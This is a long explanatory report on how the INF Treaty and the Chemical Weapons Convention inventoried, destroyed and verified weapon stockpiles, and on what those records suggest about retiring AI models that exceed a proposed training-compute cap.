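# Destroying existing arsenals under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty, and what it shows about retiring trained AI models

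## What the two treaties required and why they matter for AI models

An arms control treaty can forbid states to make new weapons and require them to destroy weapons they already own. A state can obey a ban on new weapons by doing nothing, but to destroy old ones it must record what it has, find a place to take the weapons apart, pay for the work, and let a distrustful outsider watch.

A ban on future acts can require little of the countries that sign it. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and neither had to give up any warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more, because it limited the displacement of warships and the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, which the treaty listed by name, to meet the limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025),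 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite both treaties as precedents for a limit on artificial intelligence.

Rollback is a duty to give up or destroy things that already exist. Grandfathering lets people keep things made before a rule, even though the rule would forbid making them now. Anyone who drafts a limit on a technology that has already spread has to choose between the two or combine them. AI presents this choice because the best-known proposals for an international limit would set it below the level of models that companies have already trained.

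Two treaties of the late twentieth century required states to destroy existing weapons on a large scale, and there is a long record of how it went. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention eliminated declared stocks of chemical weapons.

### The INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering to negotiate and planning to station 572 American missiles in Europe from the end of 1983. According to the history printed with the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides reduce their medium-range missiles to zero, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev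 accepted zero worldwide in July 1987. The two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

It covered ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. What the missile carried made no difference, but where it was launched from did: the ban took in conventional as well as nuclear warheads and left missiles on ships and aircraft alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. Under Article I each party had to eliminate its missiles and "not have such systems thereafter". Missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres had to be gone within three years, along with their launchers and support equipment, and the shorter-range ones within 18 months. Article VI added an ordinary ban on new things, with immediate effect: no production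 and no flight tests. (The one exception for old missiles was that each side could get rid of up to 100 of them by firing them off.)

Under the INF Treaty, "elimination" meant making a missile or launcher permanently unusable by an agreed procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites, including bases in the European countries that hosted the missiles. No international body supervised the elimination.

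Both sides finished on time. According to *INF Treaty*, a history kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States eliminated the last of its 846 missiles on 27 May 1991, and the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 1,846 a day later. Together they eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years. More than half of the American missiles were cruise missiles. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had started the dispute, and 718 shorter-range SS-12s. Because both sides had to reach zero, the Soviet Union, which had built more, had to scrap more than two missiles for every American one.

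Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing, and later of fielding, a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. This was a new missile, not one of the 2,692 destroyed under the treaty. The United States withdrew over the dispute, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, is much larger than the INF Treaty. Any state may join, and 193 have. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The bans on stockpiling and retaining require rollback, because members must get rid of the weapons they already have.

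A state that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention with a stockpile (a possessor state) had to submit a declaration listing what it held and where, then destroy everything on the list within ten years of the convention's entry into force. The Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check declarations and watch the destruction on behalf of all the members. Under the INF Treaty, each party checked the other without outside involvement.

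Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, together almost all of the declared total. The United States kept its stock at nine military sites. Both countries missed the ten-year deadline by a wide margin. On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes that members had declared. This was 26 years after the convention took effect and 16 years after the deadline.

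The OPCW's figure covers only the stockpiles that governments declared. Rozei notes that Russia and Syria have both been accused of keeping secret stocks, and according to the OPCW's announcement, old and abandoned weapons still have to be recovered.

### What there is to destroy in an AI model

A trained AI model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, in small steps, as the model processes enormous amounts of data. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without the training data, the data centre or the company that made it, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

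Making the weights is another matter. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total depends on how many chips are at work, how fast they are, how much of their top speed they reach in practice, and for how long:

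training compute = chips × operations per second × share of top speed × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10^24 FLOP would take two years at that rate. Ten thousand H100s running at the same precision and speed would need a little over a day. Large-scale training therefore happens in big data centres, which draw a lot of power and are hard to hide.

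Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training one. The same sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each, and in 2025 they cost about $500,000. A small firm could therefore run a model that it had no realistic prospect of training. This gap makes a limit on training look enforceable, but it also makes existing models hard to control, because nobody needs a large data centre to keep using them.

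### Why a cap raises the question of existing models

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, put the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They limit compute instead because operations are fairly easy to define and count.

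The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and there must be more by now.

Scher and colleagues set the cap below models that people already use, mainly because training methods keep improving. On the historical trend they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, 10^24 FLOP would train a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, so a cap just above today's best models would soon permit considerably better ones. Their draft also restricts research to slow this trend, but they still want the cap low enough to leave a margin.

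An agreement that restricts only training grandfathers existing models by default, because they have already been trained. To cover them, the agreement must also ban possessing or running them, and someone must then retire them.

The two drafts treat existing models differently. Miotti's would have states prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above the limit as well as their development. This is rollback, though the text gives no procedure or timetable for it. Scher and colleagues would let the old models run and forbid only substantial further training of them. They would allow this because many of the models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and they see no feasible way to stop people from using files already on computers all over the world.

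That argument is strong for open-weight models, but weaker for models whose weights have never left the developer's own servers, because those have a known owner and a short list of places to look. Grandfathering is also only as safe as the models it protects. Scher and colleagues accept this. They write that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls on training are not enough and governments must control inference too. They were writing in 2025 about that year's models. The longer the world goes without a cap, the more capable the models that governments would have to tolerate or remove under a later one.

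Grandfathering also raises a question of fairness between states. A country that had trained powerful models before the deadline could keep them, while countries that started later could never train equally powerful ones. A late starter might well refuse to sign on those terms. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by requiring both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered, although the side that had more had to give up more.

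### No cap is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement caps AI training, so no state or company has a treaty duty to retire a model for exceeding a cap. The subject has moved from think-tank papers into summit diplomacy, but governments have agreed to little.

In September President Trump rejected an AI slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported that even the executive who had proposed pacing the technology conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. At a summit later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. When the two presidents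 met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account includes no mention of a limit on training. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

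In October, the White House and several leading AI companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) interprets it as a path towards self-regulation. Some of the pressure to go further comes from the companies themselves. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 1 December, Euronews ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). Three years after drafting a treaty, Miotti was still urging governments to act in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

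No AI agreement exists to study, so evidence about rollback has to come from other cases, and missiles and nerve agent are imperfect substitutes. Governments owned these weapons, and hardly anyone outside the armed forces relied on an SS-20, whereas companies own most large AI models and a great many people use them every day. But the destruction of the missiles and chemical weapons is well documented, so someone negotiating the retirement of AI models can learn from the records how long it took, what it cost, and how it was verified. Verification may be the hardest part to apply to AI models. An inspector who watches a crew cut a missile in half knows that it will not fly, but other copies of a model may still exist after the inspector watches an engineer delete one.

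## How the missiles were listed, scrapped and witnessed, 1988 to 1991

The seventeen articles of the INF Treaty require both sides to destroy missiles and set the deadlines. Three attached documents, which the U.S. Department of State prints with the treaty, give the working instructions. A Memorandum of Understanding lists what each side owned and where it was. A Protocol on Elimination gives the procedure for destroying each type of missile, including where to cut it, and a Protocol on Inspection sets the rules for inspectors.

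### The lists

When the two governments signed the treaty, they exchanged lists in a memorandum, with figures as of 1 November 1987. Each entry gives a site's name and coordinates and counts the missiles, launchers and support equipment there. For Zasimovichi, a small SS-20 base in what is now western Belarus, the entry lists six each of missiles, launchers, launch canisters and launcher shelters, at 52°30′38″ north and 24°08′43″ east. The memorandum also gives the dimensions and weight of every type of missile. An SS-20 was 16.49 metres long and 1.79 metres across at its widest, and weighed 42.7 tonnes in its canister. Inspectors could measure and weigh an object to check that it was what its owner said it was, and could ignore any box too small to hold a missile.

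The two sides had to agree on what counted as a missile, because ballistic missiles come apart into stages and an SS-20 was normally kept inside its canister, a closed tube from which it was also launched. Under Article VII, the longest stage of a missile stored in pieces counted as a complete missile. An SS-20 canister also counted as a missile unless the owner could satisfy the other side that it held none. A cruise missile, which flies on wings like a small aircraft, was counted by its airframe.

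Each government vouched only for its own missile figures, and both governments' figures changed. Eleven days before the treaty took effect, the two sides exchanged notes correcting errors in it, one of which raised the American total of intermediate-range missiles from 689 to 695. In a full update in June 1988, the United States declared 846 missiles among 2,332 items at 31 sites, and the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles among 5,439 items at 130 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which hosts an official history of the inspections online. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* totals the November 1987 figures as 859 American missiles and 1,836 Soviet ones, so in seven months the American total had fallen by 13 and the Soviet total had risen by 10. After the June update, each side had to send a new one every six months.

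### The inspectors and the summer of 1988

Neither country had professional inspectors. On 15 January 1988 President Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the agency, says it had to grow quickly. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been the army attaché in Moscow, took charge on 1 February, and about 40 officers and sergeants joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington. The first estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, under General Vladimir Medvedev, was responsible for the work on the Soviet side. Each organisation had to inspect the other country's sites and escort the other country's inspectors around its own.

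Lajoie's *The INF Treaty*, written about a year into the work, explains how the agency put its teams together. The leader was usually a lieutenant colonel or a navy commander, with a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union, and two members were linguists. Some of the others came from the Pershing and cruise missile units that the treaty was eliminating, and they knew missile bases firsthand. Lajoie thought the leader mattered more than any of the specialists.

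Each side first checked the other's lists through baseline inspections. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites and compared what was there with what the owner had declared. The Americans carried out about two inspections a day.

Baseline inspections followed strict time limits. The inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival at a particular point of entry, such as Moscow, but did not have to name the site until they had been in the country for at least four hours. Within an hour of the time set for naming it, the hosts had to stop any missile, launcher or support equipment from leaving the site. They then had to get the team there within nine hours. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours on the site, with a possible eight-hour extension. They could enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold an item on the list, and post colleagues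 at the exits while they did so. If the hosts said a large container held no missile, the team could weigh it or look inside. The inspectors could not take photographs themselves, so they asked the escort to take them on instant film, with a print for each side.

The inspectors could go only to sites in the memorandum and look only for the items it covered, so it was not, as Lajoie put it, an "anyplace, anytime" system. Within those limits, they got closer to the missiles than many of them had expected. Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister for measurement, saying it became unstable outside. They later relented, and their crew removed the missile and separated its two stages, which American inspectors measured and weighed with their own instruments.

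Inspectors did find small mismatches. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who led American escort teams, told Harahan about two at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. On one visit, the Soviet inspectors found that the training missiles were not all alike. On another, they found cruise missile canisters 20 inches shorter than those in the memorandum's photographs. Boyd could see from their questions that they worried the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. The hosts spent about an hour explaining the training missiles. The inspectors noted in their report that some of the trainers differed from the memorandum, but they did not record a treaty ambiguity, the formal term for an unresolved question. The memorandum's fixed description of each item gave the inspectors something definite to ask about, and a regular channel for asking kept the discrepancy in canister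 length from becoming an accusation.

The Federation of American Scientists quotes a Soviet official as saying that by mid-August American teams had carried out 108 inspections and Soviet teams had covered 26 of their 31 sites. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that another Soviet official, landing at the Greenham Common base in England in July, had already declared that both sides were carrying out the treaty strictly. This was an early judgment, since more than half of the baseline period remained. Baseline inspections could establish that the declared sites held the listed items, but not that the lists were complete. A few missiles on neither party's list caused trouble later.

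### Notice, transport and the order of destruction

A country had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles, stating the number and type of items, the place of destruction, and the base that any intermediate-range missiles were coming from. The other side then gave 72 hours' notice before its inspectors arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*, crews could not start destroying a missile, launcher or vehicle unless inspectors were present.

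Article X of the INF Treaty required the owners to withdraw intermediate-range missiles in complete units, such as a battery of Pershing IIs, a flight of cruise missiles or a regiment of SS-20s. The journey could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of its end, the owner had to report the route, the means of transport, and the load's location at least once every four days. These rules made it harder to lose a missile between its base and the place where it was destroyed.

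As a further precaution, launchers for shorter-range missiles had to go to a different elimination site, at least 1,000 kilometres from the missiles. The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Saryozek in Kazakhstan and the launchers to Stan'kovo in Belarus. Deployed missiles of this class had to reach their elimination site within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force, long before they were due to be destroyed, so each side could see early that the other had taken them out of service.

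The owners could otherwise choose their own order, but after 29 months neither side could have deployed intermediate-range launchers for more than 171 warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II carried one, so the Soviet limit was 171 ÷ 3 = 57 SS-20 launchers. Richter calls the principle reciprocity of results. The two sides had to stay roughly balanced in the warheads they could deliver and reach zero together, but they did not have to destroy equal numbers at each step.

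### What the crews burned, blew up and cut

The Protocol on Elimination was meant to make it impossible to restore a missile. It repeatedly required crews to cut components "at locations that are not assembly joints", such as through the middle of a beam, because a launcher that has only been unbolted can be put back together.

The SS-20 burned solid fuel, which is packed into the motor and cannot be drained. The protocol let the crew either blow the missile up inside its canister or burn its stages. Any fuel, nozzles or motor casings that survived had to be burned, crushed, flattened or blown up. The crew crushed or flattened the front section, including the three re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect the warheads as they descend through the atmosphere. If the canister had not been destroyed with the missile, they had to blow it up separately, cut it in two, or crush or flatten it.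 The launcher was a truck nearly 17 metres long, and most of it stayed in one piece. The crew removed the mechanism that raised and fired the missile and cut its components in half. They also cut off and halved the truck's levelling supports, and cut at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle.

The older SS-4 used liquid fuel, and its body was largely a pair of tanks, so the crew could dismantle it with cutting tools. They cut off the engine nozzles, cut each propellant tank and the instrument compartment roughly in half, and crushed or flattened the front section. They also cut up the launch stand and the machinery that lifted the missile upright.

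For the Pershing II, another solid-fuel missile, the protocol again allowed explosion or burning, and the US Army chose burning. Lajoie describes how a crew bolted the rocket motor to a stand, ignited it, let all the fuel burn off, then crushed the empty casing and buried what was left on army land. At the Longhorn plant in Texas, Soviet inspectors weighed Pershing II stages before they were burned. At Hausen in West Germany, another crew cut up launchers that had been stationed there, which avoided flying the launchers across the Atlantic. The crew cut each chassis into two pieces of about equal size and sold the metal locally.

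The ground-launched cruise missile was the simplest to destroy. A crew at Davis-Monthan drained the fuel, sawed the airframe in two lengthwise, cut off the wings and tail, and crushed or flattened the front section. The US Air Force did this in batches, usually over a weekend, working around the clock for 48 hours with Soviet inspectors present. The crew and inspectors then went home until the next batch was ready.

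| Missile | Number | What crews did | Where | Last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 (Soviet) | 654 | Blew up most, launched 72 | Kapustin Yar; Chita and Kansk | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-12 (Soviet) | 718 | Blew them up | Saryozek | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 (Soviet) | 239 | Blew them up | Saryozek | 27 October 1989 |
| SS-4 (Soviet) | 149 | Cut them up | Lesnaya | 22 May 1990 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile (Soviet) | 80 | Cut them lengthwise | Jelgava | 5 October 1988 |
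| SS-5 (Soviet) | 6 | Cut them up | Lesnaya | 16 August 1989 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile (US) | 443 | Sawed them lengthwise | Davis-Monthan | 1 May 1991 |
| Pershing II (US) | 234 | Burned the motors, crushed the casings | Longhorn and Pueblo | 6 May 1991 |
| Pershing IA (US) | 169 | Burned the motors, crushed the casings | Longhorn | 6 July 1989 |

These dates come from the official history and from a status report, the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The two sources differ by a day in places. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives later dates for the last American and Soviet missiles, 27 and 28 May 1991 respectively. The Federation of American Scientists explains the Soviet date. On 28 May, more than two weeks after the last missile was destroyed, a crew at Sarny, in Ukraine, finished destroying the last SS-20 launchers and transport vehicles, which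 the treaty also required the Soviets to eliminate.

There were two minor exceptions to scrapping. Each side could keep up to 15 missiles for display if it first removed the propellant. If a missile was lost or destroyed in an accident, the owner had to report it within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the location.

### Destruction by launching

Article X allowed each side to destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, but this applied only to intermediate-range missiles and only for six months, until 1 December 1988. The United States did not use the option because of the cost and complexity. Soviet crews launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, in the east of the country, while American inspectors watched. A Soviet officer told Lajoie that launching was the "natural" death of a missile. All the launches were on time, and the crews never needed the standby missiles.

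A launch to destroy a missile looks like a flight test, which the treaty banned, so the protocol removed most of what a tester would want. Crews had to fire the missiles one at a time, at least six hours apart, into existing impact areas, and could not use them as targets for missile interceptors. Neither side could transmit or recover data from the flight, apart from unencrypted signals for range safety. When crews burned motors on the ground, an inspector had to confirm that the stage carried no instruments, then keep it in sight until the burning was over. Even so, Soviet commanders must have learned something about the SS-20's reliability from 72 successful launches in a row, and the Americans could see it too.

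### What the owners kept

Under the Protocol on Elimination, an owner could remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" before a missile arrived at the elimination site. The front sections that inspectors watched being crushed were therefore empty shells. Inspectors did not see the warheads being removed or track them afterwards. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling warheads, beyond separating them from the missiles. The National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* adds that the owners also removed fuel and electronics, and could use everything they removed, including the warheads, in weapons outside the treaty. Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch* makes the same point about the Pershing II's W85 warhead, which the treaty did not require anyone to destroy.

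The memorandum lists a maximum number of warheads for each type of missile, three for the SS-20 and one for every other type. The 654 SS-20s could therefore carry 1,962 warheads and the other 2,038 missiles one each, for a total of 4,000. The number of warheads that actually existed for them may have been different, because many of the missiles were in storage and neither side had to declare its warheads. The treaty did not require either side to reduce that number.

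The exemption for warheads came from the American side, according to the Texas Observer (1988), which reported on the first Pershing burn that September. The Reagan administration said that plutonium and uranium for weapons were in short supply, and that including warheads in the treaty would have shown Soviet inspectors too much about how they were built. The Texas Observer objected that while Vice President Bush watched two Pershings burn at Longhorn, their warheads were at an undisclosed location.

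The critics were right on the facts. The argument about a shortage of material assumes a wish to build more weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Bush's announcement at the ceremony that the day marked the start of reversing the arms race. The secrecy argument is harder to dismiss. An inspector has to learn something about the inside of a sealed object to confirm that it is a real warhead and not a dummy, whereas a missile is, in Lajoie's phrase, a large system with "a very obvious physical signature". If the negotiators had insisted on including warheads, they would have needed a way of checking them that neither military would accept at the time.

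The treaty was meant to remove the threat from missiles such as the SS-20, which Western Europeans feared because it could reach them from Soviet territory, and the Pershing II, which Soviet planners feared because it could reach them quickly. A warhead in a bunker without a missile posed neither threat. Its owner could still put the warhead or its material into a bomb or a submarine missile, and to that extent the danger moved elsewhere. But rebuilding the banned missile would have required new motors, new launchers and a production line, all big enough for the other side to look for. The treaty therefore abolished a class of weapon but achieved very little nuclear disarmament.

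This part of the precedent is awkward for AI models because the 1987 treaty required the owner to destroy the large, visible component but let it keep the small, secret, valuable one. In an AI system, the large component is the data centre and the small one is the weights. If a rule retired models but let companies keep the weights, they would have everything they needed to start again on suitable chips. Companies that do not want a rival's government near their files would also object to inspection, as the Americans objected to showing warheads to Soviet inspectors.

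### Pace and manpower

The treaty allowed 36 months to eliminate 2,692 missiles, an average of about 75 a month, of which 51 were Soviet and 24 American. According to yearly totals from the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides eliminated 2,141 missiles in the first two years, or about 89 a month, and the remaining 551 in the third, or about 46 a month. Much of the early speed was due to the 18-month deadline for shorter-range missiles, which covered 957 Soviet missiles and 169 American ones. Both sides met it at least a month early. By the summer of 1990 the Soviet Union had only SS-20s left to eliminate and had closed six of its eight elimination sites.

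The United States eliminated its missiles in bursts, because whole units had to be taken out of service in Europe and moved to the United States before crews could begin work. By mid-April 1991 it had eliminated 95.5 per cent of the missiles.

To watch the eliminations, the On-Site Inspection Agency sent 129 inspection teams to the Soviet Union between 1988 and 1991 and provided 64 escort teams for Soviet inspectors at American elimination sites. That is about one inspection team for every 14 Soviet missiles and one escort team for every 13 American missiles, not counting launchers and vehicles. The agency's 1994 status report lists 137 American and 109 Soviet elimination inspections. The eliminations had ended three years earlier, so the difference probably comes from how the agency counted visits. An elimination team could have up to 20 members, twice the limit for a baseline inspection.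 The agency's teams took part in more than 600 inspections and escorts of all kinds in three years.

The inspectors' work was rather monotonous. On arrival they received a schedule. They checked the number and type of items on the ground against the notification, watched the procedure from start to finish, and confirmed that it was complete. If the crew destroying the items departed from the protocol, the inspectors could tell their escort, but they had no power to stop the work. The team leader and a representative of the country that owned the items both had to confirm in writing what had been destroyed, and the inspectors' report, in English and Russian, went to both governments.

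### One SS-20, from base to certificate

The missiles at Zasimovichi show how the steps fitted together. The dates below for the base are real, and the rest follows the treaty's procedure for any SS-20 that the Soviet Union chose to blow up.

The missile first appears as one of the six in the memorandum's entry for 1 November 1987. In July or August 1988, American inspectors come to the base for the baseline inspection. Their escort hands them a diagram showing where each missile and launcher is. They count six canisters, each 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres across, and measure them if they see the need. A canister that size can hold only one SS-20, so they have no right to open it here.

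Later, the Soviet government gives 30 days' notice that it will destroy the missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, and names Zasimovichi as its starting point. The whole regiment has to move together. Before the missile reaches the range, Soviet technicians may remove its three warheads and its guidance parts with no American present. The journey takes at most 25 days, and the Soviet government reports it to the US government within two days of arrival.

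At Kapustin Yar, the Americans compared the missile with the notification. Lajoie led the team at the first elimination there, which the official history dates to 22 July 1988, though Lajoie remembered it as August. The crew had opened both ends of the canister so the inspectors could measure it, and when a rainstorm broke, several inspectors stepped inside to keep dry. Four years earlier, as an attaché in Moscow, Lajoie would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the site.

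The crew crushes the empty front section, everyone moves back to a safe distance, and the crew detonates the missile. The inspectors must then return to check that nothing is left, although Lajoie remarks that the result is clear enough from far away. The American team leader and the Soviet representative sign. Under Article X, however, the missile legally counts as eliminated only when its owner has sent a final notification, due within 48 hours, with the number, type, date and place. The next six-monthly update will list one fewer SS-20.

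Its launcher goes to Sarny, where a crew cuts it up as the protocol requires while other inspectors watch.

To close a missile base, the owner had to remove all the missiles and their equipment, demolish the structures built for them, and stop all related activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*. At Zasimovichi, that meant pulling down the six shelters and digging up or blowing up their foundations. The rubble had to stay visible to the other side's satellites for six months, or until inspectors had come to look at it. Inspectors could come within 60 days of the scheduled closing date, and if none came, the base would count as closed when the 60 days ran out. In practice, both countries inspected every site that the other declared closed. American inspectors visited Zasimovichi on 25 June 1990, and a photograph from the visit shows them standing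 with their Soviet escorts on the remains of a launch pad.

The Soviet army could then use the site for something else, even for missiles that the treaty did not cover, but the Americans could come back. Until 2001, each side could carry out a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, 20 at first and 10 by the end, at any listed base, open or closed. Lajoie mentions a former missile base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium, and adds that the inspectors could still inspect it.

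## How chemical weapons were declared, destroyed and checked

Soviet crews could blow up an SS-20 missile on an open range, where American inspectors could then examine the remains, but a rocket full of nerve agent has to be destroyed without letting any agent escape. The owner has to drain the agent, or shut the whole weapon inside something strong enough to hold it, and then change the agent chemically. Possessor states therefore needed purpose-built industrial plants, and the OPCW needed a way to inspect a plant that might run for years.

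The rules are in the 70 paragraphs of Part IV(A) of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. A US government commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, explains how American officials interpreted each paragraph.

### The declaration

A possessor state had 30 days from the convention's entry into force to submit its declaration. For every storage site, it gave a name, coordinates and a diagram showing the boundary and the bunkers. It also listed the type and calibre of each munition, the number in stock, and the nominal weight of the agent in each one. According to the American commentary, "nominal" means estimated or theoretical, so nobody had to open a shell to measure the agent inside. For agent in bulk containers, the state also gave the purity, but only if it already knew it. It identified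 each chemical by its standard scientific name and registry number rather than by military code name.

Binary weapons were harder to count. They keep two less toxic ingredients apart until shortly before use, so the stockpile may contain no finished agent. Under the annex, they are counted by the agent they could produce. The owner calculates how much agent the more important ingredient, called the key component, would yield if none went to waste. In the commentary's example, a kilogram of key component that would make 1.5 kilograms of agent counts as 1.5 kilograms. The owner must then destroy the other ingredient in proportion to the key component, and must destroy any surplus of it within the first two years of operations.

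Empty shells and bombs also counted as chemical weapons if they were designed specifically to spread poison, but guns and aircraft that can also deliver ordinary ammunition did not. The annex sorts chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the convention's strictest list, which includes sarin and mustard agent. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and special equipment. Members eventually destroyed 417,833 Category 3 items, according to *Weapons to waste*, a set of OPCW slides (Clapham and Tang, 2025).

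A state also had to declare past shipments. If it had sent or received more than a tonne of any agent in a year since the start of 1946, it had to give the other country's name, the dates and, as precisely as possible, the material's current location. For the years before 1970, it could submit whatever records survived. If both countries were members, both should have declared the shipment, so the OPCW could compare their declarations without visiting either country.

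Finally, the state submitted a general plan for its whole destruction programme. The plan had to list the plants, the amount each would destroy per year, the safety and emission standards each would meet, the estimated cost, and anything that might delay the programme.

### The freeze and the first count

A state had to keep its chemical weapons where they were from the day it declared them, if not earlier. It could remove them from storage only to destroy them, except for up to one tonne of agent a year for permitted purposes. Staff could continue routine maintenance, but they could not replace the agent or the shell bodies, or change a munition's design except to make it easier to destroy. The commentary says this was to stop states from maintaining or improving an arsenal they were supposed to be getting rid of.

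OPCW inspectors then checked the declaration by counting the munitions. They sealed the stores as they worked so that they would notice if anyone moved weapons during the count, and normally removed the seals afterwards. They then returned at times the state could not predict, on 48 hours' notice, until the store was empty. On arrival they received a list of what each building held, and they could choose to count everything, only the weapons in certain buildings, or only one type of weapon. They could also interview staff and ask for photographs, according to an inspection guide that ACS hosts. The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) reports 47 declared storage sites, of which only two, both American, were still open in late 2022.

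Counting shells does not establish what is in them. A state that wanted to keep some nerve agent could in principle move it elsewhere, fill the shells with something harmless and let inspectors watch a plant destroy them. The annex addressed this by letting inspectors choose munitions for sampling and fix a unique tag to each one, which would show any attempt to remove or alter the tag. The host could refuse to allow sampling in a storage bunker, since opening a munition there might break its own rules. The commentary gives American environmental regulations as an example. But the host had to allow the sampling by the end of destruction operations at the latest, and in the meantime it could not swap the tagged shell for another.

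### Planning a plant and its inspection together

Inspectors began work on a destruction plant long before it started operating. The state had to send the OPCW engineering drawings, piping diagrams, flow rates, temperatures and pressures, operating manuals and environmental permits, along with a description of the rooms where the inspectors would live and work. Paragraph 14 made the state responsible for building the plant so that outsiders could verify the process. If the Technical Secretariat saw a problem in the drawings, it could tell the state before the plant opened.

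For plants that opened well after the convention took effect, the annexes set these minimum lead times:

| Days before destruction began | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 | The Secretariat sent the state a draft inspection plan |
| 240 | Inspectors paid a first visit to the plant |
| 180 | The OPCW's Executive Council finished reviewing the plan, and the state and the OPCW completed a facility agreement |
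| 60 | Inspectors gained access to install and test their instruments |

A facility agreement sets out how inspectors will exercise their wide general rights at one site, and specifies the rooms, instruments and safety procedures involved. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments that oversees the OPCW's work, had to approve the inspection plan, and an objection from any one of them could hold it up. This applied to small and unusual sites too. OPCW's *Arrangement for the Destruction at the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Mobile Destruction Facility* (2010) records a Council decision on a movable plant for weapons that Japan had left in China.

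The annex made transitional arrangements for plants that were already running in 1997. One example in the commentary is the American plant on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, which was due to finish its work soon after the convention took effect. Rebuilding it to suit the inspectors would have cost a lot for little benefit.

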